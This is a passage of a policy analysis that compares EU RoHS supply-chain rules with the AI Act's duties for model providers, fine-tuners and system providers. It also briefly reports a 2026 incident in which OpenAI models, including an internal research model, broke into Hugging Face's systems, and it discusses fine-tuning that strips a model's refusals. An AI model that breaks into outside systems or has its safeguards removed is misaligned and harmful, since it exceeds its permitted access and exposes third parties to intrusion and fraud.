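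Governments spend little on RoHS. Ten countries reported between 0.3 and 4.75 full-time posts a year for implementing and enforcing it, with budgets from €10,000 to just over €400,000. Spending is low partly because many authorities seem to check mainly whether the CE marking and the declaration are in order. The Swedish results show that such checks would miss most of the products with too much lead.

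### What the rule depends on

A brand or an authority can put pressure on a component maker only if it can find the fault at a reasonable cost. This is fairly easy with lead, because an inspector can hold an XRF instrument against a solder joint and quickly see whether it contains any, and a brand can check a supplier's delivery the same way. Hexavalent chromium and phthalates are harder and need a laboratory. The instrument detects chromium but cannot distinguish the hexavalent form from the harmless ones, and it cannot identify phthalates, which consist of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. Even laboratories may disagree. In 2007 industry experts told Cliquot that the same product could give noticeably different results in China and Belgium, depending on the test and how the laboratory took its sample. Where testing is expensive or unreliable, the brand has to rely on its supplier's word, and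 the authority on the brand's. AI models have no equivalent of a lead limit that an inspector could check with a hand-held instrument.

The authority also needs a seller it can find and that has something to lose. EU law requires a responsible company inside the EU for products of this kind, but authorities told the European Commission that they found it difficult in practice to enforce the rules on imports. The European Chemicals Agency's results for all the products in REF-10 point to the same problem. The failure rate was 9% for products from manufacturers, 26% for those from importers, and 66% where inspectors could not establish the company's role. Some companies in this last group were drop-shippers, online shops that have a supplier send each order straight to the customer. Their products failed in 39 of 50 cases.

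A drop-shipper may have no warehouse for customs officers to block, and it can close its website and open another under a new name. A company close to bankruptcy has little reason to spend money on tests to avoid a fine it will never pay. In either case, little pressure reaches the component maker.

Finally, the brand needs enough influence over its suppliers to get an answer. Sony could send inspectors to thousands of factories, but a company that orders 500 chargers will probably have to accept whatever cable the factory normally uses. Even when some large customers asked Tyco for a complete list of the substances in its parts, Tyco replied that such information was typically unavailable because many suppliers considered it proprietary. According to the European Commission's evaluation, authorities' requests to companies in the supply chain for further evidence also often fail.

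Small brands can, however, benefit from the influence of large ones. Once the big electronics companies had persuaded component makers to change their materials, anyone could order the new parts from a catalogue. NewarkInOne, a large distributor, expected RoHS to affect 70% of the parts it stocked. Multinational companies often applied the EU limits worldwide because that was cheaper than making two versions of a product, although Sony had been willing to make two versions of its cables in 2001. Industry associations count about 40 jurisdictions outside the EU that have adopted similar rules.

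This helps a small brand only with standard parts that many companies make. If it needs a component that only two or three suppliers can provide, it may have to accept their terms. A small company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's AI model may be in the same position.

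## How the EU AI Act applies the same trigger to both models and products

Under a rule like RoHS, a small chatbot company would have to bargain with its model supplier for information. The EU's main law on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), gives the supplier duties of its own. These duties apply when a company supplies something on the EU market for the first time under its own name, which is almost the same trigger as in RoHS. But the AI Act applies the trigger to a general-purpose model and again to the AI system that somebody builds on it. Like RoHS, the Act creates compliance duties and leaves compensation to other laws.

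### One definition for models and systems

The Act calls the responsible company the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark", whether paid or free. This closely resembles the RoHS definition of a manufacturer. As in RoHS, placing on the market means first supply in the EU.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, apply the definition to particular cases. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and markets it, the company is the provider, not the contractor. Under RoHS, the charger brand is likewise the manufacturer, not its contract factory. If a company uploads its model to an online repository, the company is still the provider, not the repository's host. The guidelines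 are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

In the chain that led to the fraud on the telephone company's website, Company A becomes the provider of the model when it first supplies the model to another company in the EU. Company C becomes the provider of the system when it markets the chatbot under its own name. A keeps its duties as model provider when C takes on those of a system provider, and if A also sells its own chatbot, it has both sets of duties. Company B, which fine-tunes the model, becomes a provider only if its training changes the model a great deal. Company D, which puts the chatbot on its website, is a deployer.

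For systems, the Act adds another trigger, "putting into service", which includes a company's first use of a system it built for itself. A bank that develops a tool to assess loan applications is therefore a provider even if only its own staff use the tool. RoHS generally does not cover equipment that a company builds for its own use.

Only general-purpose models trigger duties at the model level. As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP, because it performs only one task. The maker of such a model is in much the same position as the solder maker, unless the model goes into a high-risk system.

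### What the model provider owes

A model provider has four basic duties, which the European Commission summarises in its published answers to common questions:

- It must keep a technical file on how it built, trained and tested the model, and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties.
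- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

RoHS has no equivalent of the AI Act's duty to inform other companies, and it gave Tyco's customers no right to a list of the substances in its parts. Under the AI Act, C is entitled to documentation from A and can complain to the AI Office if A breaks the rules. The Commission's list of what the documentation must contain includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, technical specifications and training data, but not the results of A's safety tests. Evaluation results go in the technical file for the authorities. C could therefore learn how to connect the model to its own software but not how often the model will write a fraudulent message when asked, which is C's most important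 question.

None of the four duties sets a standard for the model's behaviour. A could meet all four with a model that writes fraudulent messages for anyone who asks, whereas a leaded charger breaks RoHS even if its file is perfect. Treating the model as a product gives A paperwork but does not in itself make A answer for misuse.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU as a whole, for example by damaging public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, 100 times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so ten times as many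 of each would require 100 times the compute.

The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. However, the Commission will not accept that a model poses no systemic risk because its provider has added safeguards, which it regards as a way of meeting the duties.

These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. The systemic risks include those that arise from a model's use, so these duties cover misuse. But the rules concern large-scale harm. A fraud that takes one teacher's savings is unlikely to count as a systemic risk, although a model that made such frauds cheap and easy across Europe might pose one.

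The duties also start earlier and last longer than those in RoHS. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be before training ends. The RoHS limits do not apply to a charger that is still in the manufacturer's warehouse. After release, the Commission treats the provider's later versions as the same model, and the provider must keep its documents up to date and continue to assess systemic risks. These continuing duties partly address the criticism that EU product law concentrates on first sale.

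### What the system provider owes

For finished products, most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applicants or identifying people remotely by their faces. Others are high-risk because they perform a safety function in a product that already needs an independent check under the law covering that product, such as a medical device.

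The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use training data that meets quality criteria and prepare technical documentation. It must also have a quality management system, put the system through a conformity assessment, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The general approach is similar for a company that sells chargers under its own brand, although the assessment for chargers is much simpler.

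C's chatbot, which answers questions about telephone bills, is not high-risk. C must tell visitors that they are dealing with a machine and mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated, but the Act does not require C to assess whether a visitor could use the chatbot for fraud. Neither the Act's duties for models nor its duties for products clearly cover the fraud on D's website.

If C sold a recruitment tool instead, its suppliers would have duties towards it. Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, added breaches of this duty to the offences that can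 lead to fines.

This duty covers makers of narrow models as well as general-purpose ones. It exempts those who publish free and open-source tools or components other than general-purpose models. RoHS leaves the charger brand and the cable maker to decide whether to have a contract and what it contains. Even with the agreement the AI Act requires, C remains responsible for whether the recruitment tool complies.

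### The roles side by side

| Position in the chain | Under RoHS | Under the AI Act | Component supplier with its own duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Like a cable maker: no duties | Model provider: file, information for customers, copyright policy, training summary; more duties if the risk is systemic | Yes |
| Maker of another part for a high-risk system | Like a solder maker: no duties | Written agreement with the system provider, unless the part is a free and open-source tool or component | Yes |
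| Fine-tuner | Like a workshop that treats the cable: no duties | Provider of the modified model, if the change is large enough | Sometimes |
| Company that markets the finished product under its own name | Manufacturer: responsible for the whole product | System provider: most duties apply only if the system is high-risk | |
| Company that brings in a foreign product | Importer: may supply only complying equipment | Importer of a high-risk system: must check that it complies; may become the provider of a model whose maker has excluded the EU | |
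| Shop or other reseller | Distributor: must take due care | Distributor of a high-risk system: must make certain checks | |
| Business that uses the product | No duties | Deployer: duties mainly for high-risk systems | |

### Models that nobody sells in the ordinary way

Many companies never hand over a copy of their model. Customers use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. The European Commission considers that a provider places a model on the market when it first offers access in the EU through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website or a mobile app. A provider therefore cannot avoid the duties by keeping the model on its own servers. This seems sensible, since a company that runs the model can monitor requests and cut off a customer who misuses it, while a cable maker has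 no such control over a cable it has sold.

A model that its maker uses only internally is a harder case. Under the guidelines, the maker has placed the model on the market if it uses the model in processes essential for providing a product or service to others, or in processes that affect people's rights in the EU. An insurer that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to decide claims would be covered, even though its customers have no access to the model. A company that uses its model only to suggest menus for the staff canteen would not be covered.

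Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, seems inconsistent about the most powerful models. It states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but also that the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Both statements could apply to the same model, because an AI company may use its strongest model solely to help its own researchers.

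*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš warns that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't apply to a model just because they keep it in-house.

An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot is arguably essential to a service for others, which is one argument for covering it. But the exclusion for research is in the Act's binding definition as well as in the recital, while the statement that systemic-risk models are always covered is only in the recital. The Court of Justice may have to decide. Either way, a trigger based on first supply suits chargers better than these models, because a leaded charger that stays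 in the factory does not expose anyone in a recycling yard to lead, while an unreleased model with internet access can harm outsiders.

A model can also reach the EU indirectly. Suppose A, a Canadian company, first supplies its model to C's engineers in Singapore, and C then launches a chatbot in Spain. In the European Commission's view, the launch places both A's model and C's chatbot on the EU market, and A is the model's provider even though it sold nothing in the EU. Under RoHS, by contrast, the solder maker has no obligations, wherever its solder ends up.

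A can avoid this if it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including as part of other companies' systems. If C brings the model in anyway, C becomes the provider of the model as well as of the chatbot. It would then need a technical file on training it did not carry out and a public summary of data it may never have seen. An importer of chargers with a doubtful file can have a laboratory measure the lead in a charger. C could not reconstruct A's training data by testing the model, so it would probably have to find another model or stay out of the EU.

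### Open-source exemptions

Providers that give their models away under a free and open-source licence need not keep the technical file, prepare the separate documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

The conditions require that anyone be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and that the provider publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires large companies to pay. A model also does not qualify if people can use it only on the provider's website and have to view advertisements there. The provider may still sell optional support, and the licence may contain proportionate restrictions on uses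 that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

RoHS makes no such exception for products that companies give away. The AI Act makes one because open-source models support research and because publishing them already provides much of the transparency the duties aim for. The published information must at least describe the model's capabilities and limitations. But a company that builds on a free model has no right to the fuller documentation, and it often has no contract under which to request it.

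### The ban on systems without safeguards

The Digital Omnibus also introduced the rule that comes closest to making a company answer for misuse. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. The latter means realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. Legislators were responding partly to the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

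The ban applies to a company that places such a system on the market or puts it into service if the system's purpose is to make this material. It also applies if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the system from making the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people observe or report.

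Suppose C sells an app for retouching holiday photographs, and users discover that a simple instruction makes it undress the people in them. Although C never intended this, C breaks the ban if it has no adequate safeguards. C would not break the ban if a user had to rewrite a substantial part of the software to get the same result.

The ban also applies to deployers, but only if they use a system intending to make the prohibited material. A newspaper that uses C's app to crop photographs does not break the ban, even if the app has no safeguards or accidentally produces a nude. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so criminal law, rather than the ban, applies to people who make these images for themselves.

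Article 5 refers only to AI systems, so it does not bind model providers as such. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. If A supplies the image model inside C's app, the ban applies to C. It also applies to A if A runs its own image generator, because A is then the provider of that system.

It is less clear whether the ban covers open-source releases. The European Parliament and Council evidently expected it to cover some, since they mention such releases when explaining which corrective measures are reasonable. A model packaged with a program for generating images could well count as a system, but a file containing only the model's parameters probably would not.

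Some of the safeguards that the legislators list are nevertheless easiest for the model's maker to provide, such as removing harmful images from the training data and training the model to refuse. C can provide others, such as filtering the output and detecting abusive users. C needs adequate protection overall, whether it builds this itself or buys a model that already has it. The ban can therefore put pressure on A as RoHS does on the cable maker, through a customer that cannot lawfully sell a product with a bad component.

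The standard is less strict than a lead limit, which applies however careful the brand was. The legislators ask whether the safeguards are reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of the material. One image that slips past a good filter does not necessarily put C in breach. But C has to respond when people report misuse, so its responsibility continues after the first supply.

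When EU legislators wrote a rule about misuse, they put the duty on the company that markets the finished system, as RoHS does. They limited the ban to two kinds of material that are almost never legitimate, so it would not have helped the retired teacher. Fraudulent messages are harder to define this way, because a warning that a customer's telephone line will be disconnected may be genuine.

### What the authorities can enforce

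The Commission alone enforces the rules on model providers, through its AI Office. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, when Brussels became what Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) calls "the world's top AI regulator". Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

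The Commission can demand information, test a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from companies that build on the models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative and interprets the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready.

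Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Signing it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a charger brand gains by following a harmonised standard. However, the Commission will focus its checks on whether signatories follow the code.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office generally supervises the main exceptions, which are systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Under the Omnibus, the office can inspect these companies' premises and impose daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate. The AI Office would therefore supervise A's own chatbot, and a national authority would supervise C's. If the national authority suspected that a fault in C's chatbot came from A's model, it would have to ask the AI Office to request the model's technical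 file.

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The requirement for suppliers to make written agreements is in the same part of the Act, so it is postponed too. In December 2026, a company that trains a general-purpose model therefore has more duties in force than one that uses the model to build a recruitment tool, which is the reverse of the position under RoHS.

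The delay may also have effects after 2027, because a generous transitional rule covers high-risk systems already on the market. RoHS applies new limits to each item separately, but the AI Act applies its high-risk duties based on when the provider supplied the first unit of that type. A company that lawfully launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new private customers without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. If it intends the tool for public authorities, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply.

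## When a company that fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for it

Company B, which fine-tunes A's model on transcripts of customer-service calls, has the least settled position in the chain. Depending on how much B changes the model, the EU may treat it as the provider of a new model or as a customer with no model-level duties. The test mostly measures how much computing the change required. Unlike this test, the one for companies that change a finished AI system resembles the rule in RoHS.

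### The one-third test

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model may turn it into a new model. However, the Act does not specify what kind of modification is enough, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

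For some large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose A trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. B then fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, or a million call transcripts of 1,000 tokens each.

- A's original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
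- One third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- B's fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

B used one five-thousandth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Eight Nvidia H100 chips could do B's fine-tuning in about 30 hours if they ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples. The same chips would need almost 17 years to reach the threshold.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so B would exceed the threshold only by training on more than five trillion tokens, a third as many as A used. The Commission made the threshold relative because a fixed number of FLOP would cover companies that modify large models but not those that make the same change to small ones. But the relative threshold treats models differently if their makers used different amounts of data. If A had trained its model on only 1.5 trillion tokens, B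 would become a provider by training on more than 500 billion.

If B neither knows nor can estimate how much compute A used, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. A's 70-billion-parameter model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so B's threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²². B would then cross it by training on 79 billion tokens instead of five trillion. A supplier that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customer responsible for a modification that would otherwise fall below the threshold.

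It may also be unclear who modified the model. Many companies fine-tune through an API, sending their data to the original provider, which runs the training and keeps the resulting model on its own computers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and suggests that control over the model's weights (its parameters) may be an important factor. If the provider keeps the weights, it might count as the modifier even though its customer chose the data.

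### What the new provider owes

If B becomes a provider, its duties under the guidelines cover only its modification. It must document what it changed and which data it added, and its copyright policy and public training summary need to cover only the new data. A remains the provider of the original model.

If A's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so B also takes on the additional duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission reasons that A cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change those risks.

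In an earlier consultation document, described in Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the AI Office suggested that a modifier should also become a provider if its training took the combined compute past 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. Suppose A used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and B added 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, so B would have been a provider under the proposal. The final guidelines' rules for modifiers do not include this condition, and B falls below their indicator because it used less than a third of A's compute. Hacker and Holweg supported the condition because it would stop companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by dividing the training between them.

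### A modification above the line

In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet its criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". A modification that probably meets it appeared within a year.

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. Cursor's vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into this base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training.

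On that figure, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the first part of the work as further pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training favours the more successful attempts.

Some of this compute may not count. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters, and it is debatable whether that includes the compute a model uses while attempting a task. For models with systemic risk, the Commission generally counts all compute that improves the model's capabilities. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if about eight-ninths of Cursor's compute were excluded, so a rough estimate is enough here.

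The next version seems to exceed the threshold by even more. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the compute, and Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 for 7.5% each, which would make the modification 17 times the threshold.

Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model, since the duties apply only to those. Hacker and Holweg note that the AI Office's consultation document gave models that can only write code as examples of narrow models, but they disagree because code runs everything from hospitals to financial markets. The final guidelines leave coding off their list of narrow tasks and treat code as a form of text, which makes this argument harder for Cursor to make. If Composer 2 does count as a general-purpose model and Cursor supplies it in the EU, Cursor is probably its provider.

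Moonshot's permission would not change that, because the one-third test concerns only what Cursor did with the model. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership.

### Changing a finished system

For AI systems, the relevant rule is in the Act itself. Under the current text, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out with the July 2026 amendments, a company takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

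- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification of any size is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A company can also become a provider without changing the software, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

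The rule on names resembles the RoHS rule for a supermarket that sells chargers with its own logo, but it covers only high-risk systems and lets the companies allocate the duties differently by contract. Hacker and Holweg would extend it to general-purpose models. A company called Prompt would then become a model provider if it offered its staff somebody else's model as "PromptCompany-GPT". They think the company could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". A supermarket could not avoid its RoHS duties that way, because an invented name can also be its trademark.

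Once a new company becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system, but it must help its successor. The Digital Omnibus specified that, where relevant, the original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing.

The company that provided the original system can avoid this duty to share information by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. For a chatbot company, one sentence in its terms of use might be enough. A customer who ignored that sentence would have the full duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information needed to fulfil them. The customer might still have a claim under a separate rule, which has no such exception and requires suppliers to high-risk systems to make a written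 agreement. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, regards the relationship between these two rules as unclear.

### The retailer's recruitment software

Schnurr's paper has some useful test cases. He wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies and regulators. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series. They are not responsible for its conclusions, but companies that sell or use AI systems have an interest in how often an update triggers a new assessment.

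In the first case, a retailer buys a high-risk system that screens applications for entry-level jobs, and the vendor has assessed it for that purpose. The retailer then starts using the system to decide which existing employees to promote, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of the candidates. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider. The retailer would then need a new conformity assessment, but under the Blue Guide it would not have to repeat tests on anything the modification did not affect.

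The table shows what happens if only one thing changes, along with two cases that begin with a general chatbot.

| Change | Who makes it | Does responsibility move? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening covers every advertised job, not just entry-level ones | Retailer | Unclear: the software is the same, but it affects more people |
| The system is retrained on the past year's applications | Retailer | Unclear: the update is routine, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
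| The scoring weights change and the cut-off is lower | Retailer, through the vendor's own settings | Unclear: neither the code nor the training data has changed, but the risks may have |
| A newer general-purpose model replaces the one inside the system | Vendor | No, but the vendor may need a new assessment |
| A company builds a tool on a chatbot to filter and rank CVs | Company that builds the tool | Yes: it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose |
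| Personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and rank the candidates themselves | Employer | Disputed |

Whether the retailer becomes responsible depends largely on what the vendor wrote in its original assessment. The retailer can adjust the scoring weights and cut-offs without becoming a provider if the vendor tested the system with a range of them, but the same adjustment might make the retailer responsible if the vendor tested only the default settings. Schnurr observes that vendors therefore have a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs the vendor more, while a narrow one may leave its customers to pay for new assessments later.

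The disputed case could affect a very large number of employers. In a similar example, Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr is less certain about staff who only summarise or compare CVs. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems, which would fit badly with a law meant to match duties to risks.

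Screening candidates differs from summarising their CVs because screening rejects people, but a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification can have the same effect. It seems unrealistic to expect an employer to carry out a conformity assessment because one member of staff pasted six CVs into a chatbot. A sensible rule would probably depend on whether the employer had adopted the chatbot for this work, although that would give employers a reason not to ask what their staff were doing.

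AI agents, which can plan and use other software with little supervision, make purpose even harder to determine. An agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job applicants as part of a broader task, even though no one decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr doubts that the rule on changed purposes suits systems that in effect choose their own purposes.

Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could periodically check whether a series of updates, each too small to count on its own, adds up to a substantial modification. He would otherwise exempt routine updates from the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems.

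The AI Office has been preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, which could settle some of these cases. They had still not been published in June 2026, when Schnurr published his paper, although the Commission had already issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### A resoldered charger and a fine-tuned model

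RoHS could treat B in two ways. If A's model is a component, B has no duties, like a workshop that treats a cable before a factory builds it into a charger. If A's model is a finished product already on the market, B is more like the dealer who resolders used chargers and sells them.

Under Article 11 of RoHS, that dealer takes on the manufacturer's duties if the repair, however small, may have affected compliance. The dealer becomes responsible for the whole charger, whereas a fine-tuner that exceeds the one-third threshold generally has to document only its own changes.

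Article 11 would be hard to apply to models because it depends on a standard that the modified product might fail. Chargers must meet a limit on lead, but the basic duties on model providers set no standard for how a model behaves. A rule about changes that "may affect compliance" would have little to apply to unless the EU first set such a standard.

High-risk systems do have such standards, on matters including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. This makes the test for substantial modification much closer to Article 11, though it is more lenient in exempting changes that the original provider planned and assessed in advance. RoHS has no such exemption for dealers, who could not realistically arrange every future repair with the original brand.

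### For and against measuring compute

The main advantage of the one-third test is certainty. B can calculate before training whether it will become a provider, using a one-line formula. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in compute estimates. As Williams and colleagues note, a compute threshold is relatively easy to measure and tends to apply to the companies with the most resources.

It also protects small companies. The European Commission explains that most fine-tuning will not trigger the duties, so the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. A company with five employees that adapts a model to answer questions about plumbing does not need a copyright policy or a representative in Brussels. The developer of the original model has already documented it, and the authorities would learn little from thousands of nearly identical files from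 that developer's customers.

However, a modification that uses little compute can be dangerous. Williams and colleagues give the example of a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. They also regard any particular threshold as somewhat arbitrary and open to manipulation, since a company can stop training just below it. The Commission bases its threshold of a third on an "expectation" that modifying a model with this much compute will change it significantly. The guidelines contain no experimental evidence for choosing a third instead of, say, a tenth.

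Hacker and Holweg describe a company that uses hate speech from an internet forum to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the company doesn't count as a provider, it has no duty to assess the result. The original provider has no such duty either, because it did not do the fine-tuning, and the rules for high-risk systems do not apply to an ordinary chatbot. No company would then be responsible under the Act for the dangerous fine-tuning.

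B's position in the fraud example is similar. B may have weakened the refusals that A trained into the model, but it used one five-thousandth of the compute needed to become a provider. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that B had significantly changed the model. But the Commission's published explanation for companies treats the figure almost as a fixed rule, and B could reasonably rely on that.

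A company can give a model new instructions, remove a filter or connect it to a collection of documents without using any additional training compute. It may not be clear whether doing so changes the model or only the system around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) identifies this as a question that must be settled before deciding how large a change creates a new model.

### Looking at consequences

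One alternative would be to presume that every fine-tuned model is substantially different unless tests show otherwise. This would be the closest equivalent to Article 11 of RoHS. Hacker and Holweg think it fits the Act's focus on risk but is too demanding for many of the companies that would have to run the tests.

They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong because of the modification. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. Connecting a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency would probably make a company a provider, even though it involves no training, while connecting it to an ordinary company archive normally would not.

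This approach would cover the company that fine-tunes a model on hate speech, because the danger is obvious from the data. It would be less reliable for B. Customer-service transcripts look harmless, and Hacker and Holweg expect well-curated industrial data to raise few concerns. But they also warn that even minor fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. A review that relies on foresight is likely to miss those changes, and the company doing the review has a financial reason not to look closely.

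### Comparing the models' behaviour

A more direct method is to test the model before and after the modification. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest two measures for doing this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

The first compares the models' abilities. Testers score both models in four broad cognitive domains and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Suppose the original scores 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5, and the modified version scores 4.3, 3.5, 2.6 and 2.5. The distance between them is 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. If this exceeded a threshold set by regulators, the modified version could count as a new model.

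The second measure compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the calculation subtracts the agreement that one would expect from independent models with the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. The similarity is therefore (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would.

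Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first measure, because general-purpose models are defined by the range of things they can do. They leave policymakers to choose the threshold and acknowledge that the testing could be moderately burdensome. Compute might be a less burdensome substitute, but they argue that researchers would first need to establish how well it predicts changes in behaviour. That relationship probably differs between training methods and between kinds of change, since adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one.

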